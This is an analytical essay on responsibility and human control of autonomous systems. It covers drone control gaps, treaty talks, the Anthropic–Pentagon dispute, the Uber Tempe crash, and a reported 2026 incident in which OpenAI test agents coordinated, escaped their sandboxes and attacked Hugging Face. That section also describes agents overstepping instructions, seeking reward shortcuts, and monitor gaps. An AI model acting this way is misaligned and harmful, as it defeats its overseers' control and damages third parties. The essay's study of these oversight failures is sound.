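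Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people believe in the gaps. They say people sometimes forget that a terrible event can be an accident, and also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he could have decided not to drive. With a machine, the person who made the earlier mistake may be an engineer far away. People also ask how much blame a human would deserve for the same act, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider the wrong comparison. If a machine is not a moral agent, they argue, we should compare it to a young child, and nobody thinks there is a gap in responsibility when a young child does some damage. This is convincing when the damage is minor, but less so when somebody has given the child a weapon.

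They think the real problem is a gap in control. A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control, meaning responsiveness to moral reasons, that it ought to have or imitate. They also say that a machine has a control gap exactly if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has such a gap from the moment he starts the engine, even if he gets home safely, while a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes does not. The acceptable level of risk can be lower for a machine than for a person, so a drone that makes slightly fewer mistakes than a soldier may still have a control gap.

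This has a practical advantage in the Libyan case. We can ask how often a Kargu-2's software mistakes a civilian for a soldier in dust or poor light without first finding out whether one killed anyone, or who did what. If it makes that mistake too often, somebody has a duty to fix it now. For machines, this duty falls mainly on the people Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

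They describe four ways to close a gap. One is to make the machine a moral agent, which nobody knows how to do with a drone. Another is to let human operators correct its decisions. Engineers can also add safety barriers, such as a fuse that disarms the drone when it leaves a marked area. Finally, regulators can restrict where armies may use it, for example by keeping it away from towns.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that a control gap in a machine will be due to a failure by its enablers, who are then to blame. That doesn't follow from their definition. A drone could be more dangerous than anyone should accept even though its makers had tested it as well as anyone knew how. It would then have a control gap for which nobody was to blame. So Sparrow's problem can still arise, although much less often than he thought. Even then, we would have a good reason to ground the drone. Veluwenkamp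 and Hindriks also don't say how much risk is acceptable in war, where the people at risk have not agreed to any of it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners had been demanding human control for years by then. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in a report to the Human Rights Council that robots might soon make targeting decisions themselves. The same month, a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. One member, the British group Article 36, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and diplomats took up the phrase when they first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014.

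The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" excludes an operator who has two seconds to approve each target and always presses yes, but it doesn't specify how many seconds would be enough. This vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, since governments that disagreed about particular weapons could all endorse it. It also makes the phrase less useful to an engineer or a court. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes to model its definition on a legal doctrine under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Philosophers have instead asked whether a system responds to human reasons and whether its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands it.

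In the United States, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment differs from control, because a commander who studies the area, the weapon and the likely targets before a launch has exercised judgment even if she can't call the weapon back afterwards. Since the level of judgment need only be "appropriate", it can also vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires testing, and senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use.

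The ICRC's 2021 proposals are much stricter. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand and predict, and any that target people. They would allow others only with human supervision and limits on targets, area and duration. A Kargu-2 that found and attacked soldiers by itself would be illegal under these rules even if it never made a mistake, whereas it could be allowed under the US directive if it passed its tests and reviews.

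Governments have not settled this disagreement. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

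The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, which doesn't need consensus, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

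### Who decides what a system may be used for

An operator who can call off every attack controls the weapon's behaviour, but someone else usually decides what the weapon is for. In 2026, the US military and Anthropic fought over who should decide what Claude could be used for. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* values their contract at $200 million. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

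When negotiations failed, the Pentagon used the law on government purchasing. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, which allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and those of its contractors. Anthropic challenged the two declarations in separate courts, and the results differed:

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
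|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" might compromise a system | "Any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Bad intent needed? | Yes | No, though one of three judges disagreed |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

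Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, so both rulings stand. But the Pentagon needed only one of the two statutes to exclude Claude from its contracts, and it has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision by mid-November.

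The Pentagon therefore won the dispute over which suppliers it buys from, but it did not get Claude for all lawful uses, as it had asked. Anthropic kept its model out of the uses it objected to, but it lost the customer and has no say over what the Pentagon does with another company's model. A supplier's conditions can restrain a buyer only as long as the buyer needs that supplier. Neither ruling settled whether the United States should have fully autonomous weapons.

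A maker can restrict use by contract, but it can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and this worried the appeals court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in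 theory send updates.

If a model refuses to choose targets for a drone, this safeguard preserves some of its maker's control over how others use it, but the officer relying on the model loses some control over how it behaves and may see the refusal as a malfunction. She may reasonably want to know before a battle what the model will refuse to do. She could learn much of this from clear terms and thorough testing, but they would not settle who should set the limits. An elected government has a better claim to decide how its army fights than a company's managers, who are unelected and answer to the company's owners and the courts. But a rule permitting "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and there is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

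## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe: what it takes for a human to be in control

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a car that Uber was testing hit and killed her. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

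Unlike an officer who launches an autonomous drone and may be miles away when it strikes, Vasquez was sitting in the car with a steering wheel and brake pedal within reach. She could have switched the software off at any moment. In one sense a human was in control of the car, although she did not touch the wheel until a fiftieth of a second before the impact.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), says the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit.

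| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and along the next lane | No response |
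| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registered an emergency but held off braking |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
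| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object that was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for it to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the test car's, as a car or bicycle normally would. She was walking across that lane towards the test car's lane.

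Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so they programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but nothing warned her that the delay had begun. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second, leaving about 12 feet between it and Herzberg.

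After the second was up, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the engineers had designed it to sound an alarm and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of impact.

Vasquez had looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet Uber provided for notes on the car's performance, but the tablet's records show that she had not. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough for Vasquez to have seen Herzberg, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

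### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

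Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road at times to do her job, and nobody sat next to her to notice if she was looking at her phone.

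Uber had reversed both decisions by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and it had put a second person back in the car.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter went to the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, according to Wamsley in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the County Attorney gave no further explanation.

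Vasquez originally faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, attributed the crash to several parties. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their tendency to stop paying attention. The other contributing factors were Arizona's lax supervision of such tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

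### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had left "meaningful human control" vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, published 18 days before the crash. They wrote mainly about weapons but also applied their ideas to automated driving.

They started from guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza proposed in 1998 as the kind of control a person needs to be responsible for an action. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, both recognising them and acting on them, in a wide enough range of situations. The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man fails this second condition even if he responds to reasons very well, because the reasons are somebody else's.

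To make a process her own, a person has to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew how it worked when she chose to rely on it. This account doesn't depend on the libertarian view of free will that caused trouble for Johnson's argument about computers.

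Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into conditions that engineers and managers can design for.

**Tracking** replaces responsiveness to reasons. The system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a program may sort photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by checking for snow in the background. Because it tracks snow, it will label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

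The **tracing** condition, which replaces ownership, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think that only commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody then meets the condition.

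### Where control failed in Tempe

The most important reason a car should track is that it should not run people over. Arizona law requires drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians on any road, including pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. Uber's software tracked this reason badly because its predictions of what Herzberg would do depended on a label that was usually wrong and kept changing.

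The one-second wait tracked a different reason, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. This concern was sensible, since other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times, though not necessarily because of false alarms. The engineers expected the driver to protect pedestrians by responding during that second.

Tracking applies to the whole system, which includes the driver as well as the software. Even with poor software, the car might have responded to Herzberg in time if the driver had been attentive. But Vasquez was looking at the console, and neither the driver nor the software responded in time. The software was also poor at alerting the driver, since it registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but sounded the alarm a second later.

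We can't apply the tracking condition without first deciding which reasons are relevant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. Otherwise, someone could object that the car did track the reasons of Uber's managers, who wanted to test more cars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can track bad reasons. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't obey the laws of war, and the weapon is still under meaningful human control. But that commander gets the attack she wanted, and nobody at Uber wanted the car to hit a pedestrian. The relevant reasons are easy to decide in Tempe, but people might disagree about them for a car that brakes so cautiously that it causes accidents behind it.

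Tracing gives different results for the driver, the engineers and the managers. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the software on. The NTSB found that she understood how the system worked. She also knew that her job was to prevent a crash, so she comes close to meeting the condition. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people must be psychologically capable of doing their part and motivated to do it. They also think operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty. Vasquez inspected the car before she set off, but she could not learn from that how well she would concentrate later.

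The engineers understood the software's limits better than anyone. Uber trained its drivers to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, a danger it had not programmed the car to anticipate. It is less clear whether the engineers considered themselves answerable for a death. If they assumed the driver would be responsible, they were in a similar position to the programmers in the weapons example.

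The managers understood least about the people in the cars. They had no safety department, and the head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rules on phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Since they checked so few videos, they should have suspected that more drivers were breaking the rules.

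Uber's managers had the videos, so in a weak sense they were "in the position to understand" the danger, and on this reading Uber met the tracing condition. This makes the condition too easy to meet, because a manager who never watches the videos meets it as easily as one who watches them every day. The weak reading is useful for deciding whom to blame afterwards, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. On that stronger reading, the managers failed most clearly.

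They also point out that changing a machine's surroundings can improve control over it, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes. The median of the road in Tempe had brick paving that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

### A partner or a scapegoat

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, connects an automated car with the people around it in a different way. He accepts that such cars have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argues that they act together with the people who start, supervise and manage what they do, not on their own. *Instrumental Robots* explains that Nyholm calls this supervised agency, in which the machine pursues a goal according to certain rules, under an authority who can stop it or take over. To determine responsibility, we should look at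 the humans' roles in the collaboration. Nyholm concludes that there is much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps than many philosophers think.

This adds to Johnson and Verdicchio's triad of user, designer and artefact, which has no separate place for a person who watches the machine while it runs. But it leaves open who was in charge in Tempe. Vasquez could stop the car, while Uber chose the route, wrote the software and could rewrite it. Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

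de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to Nyholm that the worry about gaps is still justified when several people are involved but have no obvious shared collaboration. This is a better objection for other cases than for Tempe, where everyone worked for the same company and Vasquez had a clear job description. It would apply more strongly if one firm had made the car, another had written the software and a passenger had been asleep in the back. In Tempe, the difficulty for Nyholm is that Uber had arranged for somebody to supervise the car and then did little to make sure that she was doing it.

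In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold such a supervisor responsible for the behaviour of a system over which she had limited control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident or by design, and that it protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

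The idea fits the legal outcome in Tempe quite well, since Vasquez was convicted and Uber was not. It fits her conduct less well, because she could have braked and her employer had told her not to use her phone. Most people would think that someone who had agreed to watch the road but streamed a television show instead deserved some of the blame.

Suppose, however, that another driver had left her phone at home and looked down for five seconds to record a fault on the tablet, as Uber had asked her to. She would have looked up at the same moment and hit Herzberg at the same speed. If prosecutors had charged her but not Uber, that would have been a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez's case is less clear because she was also at fault, but her fault does not reduce Uber's, since the company would have been just as careless if she had happened to look up in time.

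### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The NTSB regards long distraction like Vasquez's as a typical effect of automation complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system carefully enough. Researchers have found such complacency in simulations of industrial control rooms and among air traffic controllers, and it has played a part in aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB says the findings are consistent and that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It also cited drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause of two earlier crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. Those cars could steer and slow down for traffic but needed constant supervision.

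People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This means that improving a machine can make its supervisor less reliable. A driving instructor stays alert partly because her pupil makes a mistake every few minutes. Vasquez had completed 73 laps, or about 820 miles, with the software driving. If we suppose that it made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 laps, the chance that she would have seen at least one by then is

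1 − 0.999^73 ≈ 7%.

If Uber had made the software ten times safer, the chance would have been about 0.7%. Nearly all drivers in her position would have learned from experience that nothing happens when they look away.

Better software could still have made the roads safer, even if it made drivers more complacent. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 1,000 laps and drivers miss one in ten of them, which gives one crash every 10,000 laps. If the software then makes ten times fewer mistakes, but drivers become so complacent that they miss half of them, there is one crash every 20,000 laps. With these invented figures, the number of crashes halves, but it would have fallen by 90% if drivers had stayed as attentive as before.

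The research the NTSB cites dates from 1982 to 2010, so it predates today's AI systems. But people would probably not find it easier to keep watching a more capable machine if it also failed less often.

What supervision requires also depends on how much time the supervisor has. Sumner could take his time finding and fixing his coding agents' mistakes, because their code didn't reach Bun's users until he accepted it. Vasquez had to notice a mistake and correct it within seconds, after a long period with nothing to do. Telling a supervisor in her position to try harder is unlikely to help much.

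After the crash, Uber changed the job as well as the training. It limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and gave note-taking to the second employee. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away from the road for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. At first, Uber tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. The NTSB thought the second employee and the cameras began to address the problem. A camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether she is thinking about the road, so lowering the speed also made sense.

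### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

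These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for certain listed purposes, including hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars have separate approval rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to a test car like Uber's.

Even so, the Tempe crash is a useful test of the article, because Uber had met many of its requirements. Vasquez had been trained in the system's limits. She had the authority to take over, and she could do so by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. A regulator who checked only for these things might well have passed Uber.

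Awareness of automation bias would probably not have saved Herzberg either, since nearly every driver who uses a phone at the wheel knows that it is dangerous. The most important word in Article 14 is therefore "effectively". A regulator who took it seriously would ask how often overseers catch the system's mistakes on ordinary working days. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that their security staff examine. Uber confronted its trainees with motorised dummies that behaved like pedestrians, but only on a closed course, where the trainees knew to expect an obstacle.

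## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: whether developers control what a system can do

Rafaela Vasquez had one car to watch, but in July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of their hacking skills. It did not run the software it used elsewhere to monitor its agents' written reasoning. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but it took more than a week to find out what they had done.

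### How a test became an attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its released products from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part.

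Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck discovered they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and over 70,000 messages and files. Agents also got onto the internet through the same service. OpenAI reports that the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that,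 according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

The agents had already worked out the hidden data within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

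OpenAI's accounts give this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No response |
| Late May | Agents shared notes and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the tests went on |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
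| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the software service fail | Repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No response |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | No response |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer |
| 19 July | An alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
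| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement a day later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI agrees that it should have responded earlier to some of them. It says the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not understand what the message board meant, although other staff had seen it. OpenAI did badly on the tracing condition, which requires that someone suitably placed understands what a system can do.

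Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's report is more independent, but two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

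### What OpenAI could still stop

OpenAI lost control of the agents' behaviour. No person approved the attack or restrained it while it was going on. A few agents restrained themselves or one another, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent, which had no more authority, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

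OpenAI kept control of how other people used the research model by never giving customers access to it. This didn't protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own use of the model, a hacking test without the usual filters, led to the attack.

OpenAI could also still shut the model down. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped, though six days later it found one remaining version and shut it down. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

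OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said that it would resume training only once it was confident that it had extra safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

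A developer can therefore lose control of what its agents are doing and still be able to end the run, but that ability doesn't help until someone knows there is a reason to use it. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know that it should. Even knowing may not be enough if people react slowly. California alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

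### Why nobody knew what the agents could do

Uber's engineers could have looked up the one-second delay because they wrote it into their car's software, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule about leaving notes for other agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens shortcuts that earn a reward. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behavior.

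The teamwork seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task, using a tool for sending messages. It believes that the agents generalised from this training and began to collaborate even without such a tool or a shared task. The developers wanted the model to learn a useful skill, but they had no way to specify that it should use the skill only when they approved.

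Developers can test for abilities that they didn't specify, but tests cover only some of the circumstances a system may meet. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would find a way to contact the others. In a test with 1,000 agents, the chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%.

With 20,000 agents, it is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

A developer could easily see no instance of the behavior in the smaller test and then have it occur in the larger one. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently, so it understates the problem. In July, more than 50 other agents joined within a few hours after one agent left a message on the main board.

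The results also depend on how the developer sets up the test. OpenAI later found that giving the models ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. A tester who used only this setup would have been reassured, but would have learned little about what the models might do without it. Removing the safeguards to find out is dangerous, as AISI also discovered when it tested Mythos 5.

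Even a thorough test of each agent by itself would have missed some of what happened, because it wouldn't have shown how well the agents worked together. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and posted them on the message board, and others used them. Another handed out hundreds of assignments. Their coordination was far from perfect, and at one point some agents complained that others were blocking their work and ignoring requests to stop.

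Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI deliberately had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their isolated computers and reached the internet, although OpenAI says it found no route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws. The test was sensible, but it could not show that no others were left. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

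### A proof about every possible program

It would be better to have a procedure that could determine in advance whether any given AI system would do harm. In 2021, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no such procedure is possible. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

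Turing showed that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a checker, we could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

The argument about harm then goes as follows:

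1. Suppose that a procedure could always tell whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input for it. Write a new program that works through T's steps as a pure calculation, which hurts nobody, and does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. The new program will do harm if T stops, and otherwise it won't.
4. So by asking whether the new program is harmful, we could find out whether T stops.
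5. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. So no procedure can always tell whether a program will do harm.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program, not one that leaves some programs undecided. The Rust compiler faces a similar limit. No compiler can identify exactly which programs will misuse memory, so Rust's normal rules also reject some that wouldn't, and programmers have to rewrite them. An AI developer could likewise refuse to run anything that a strict checker had not cleared.

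This approach has worked for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and there is no agreed specification of "harmless" to check them against. Nobody has verified a model nearly as capable as those in the July attack.

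The proof also faces a technical objection, because Turing's result is about machines with unlimited memory and real computers have a fixed amount. If a program on a real computer receives no outside input, we could in principle run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state and so will repeat forever. But a memory of just 300 bits has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the objection is correct, but this method is impractical for checking a real AI system.

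A better reply is that we can often control things we can't predict. A zoo can contain a tiger without predicting what it will do tomorrow, because the zoo knows how high the tiger can jump. Similarly, it may be easier to prove that a computer sends nothing to the internet than to prove that the model running on it is harmless. OpenAI relied on such a barrier in July, but it failed because the software service it depended on had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. A simpler barrier that had been proven secure might have held. But it would have made the agents less useful, because OpenAI had provided the service so that they could install software. It also couldn't have stopped an agent from misleading the people who read its answers.

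The undecidability argument therefore gives little reason to think that any particular AI system is uncontrollable. Nobody can yet verify the systems we have, which is a much better reason for caution and doesn't depend on Turing's proof.

### Whether advanced AI can be controlled at all

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that sufficiently advanced AI can't be controlled, and he has collected impossibility results like this one in support. His own arguments include a paradox in which an AI ordered to disobey can't obey without disobeying, so there is at least one order it can't carry out. This is true, but soldiers can't carry out that order either, and a sergeant who gives it doesn't lose control of his platoon.

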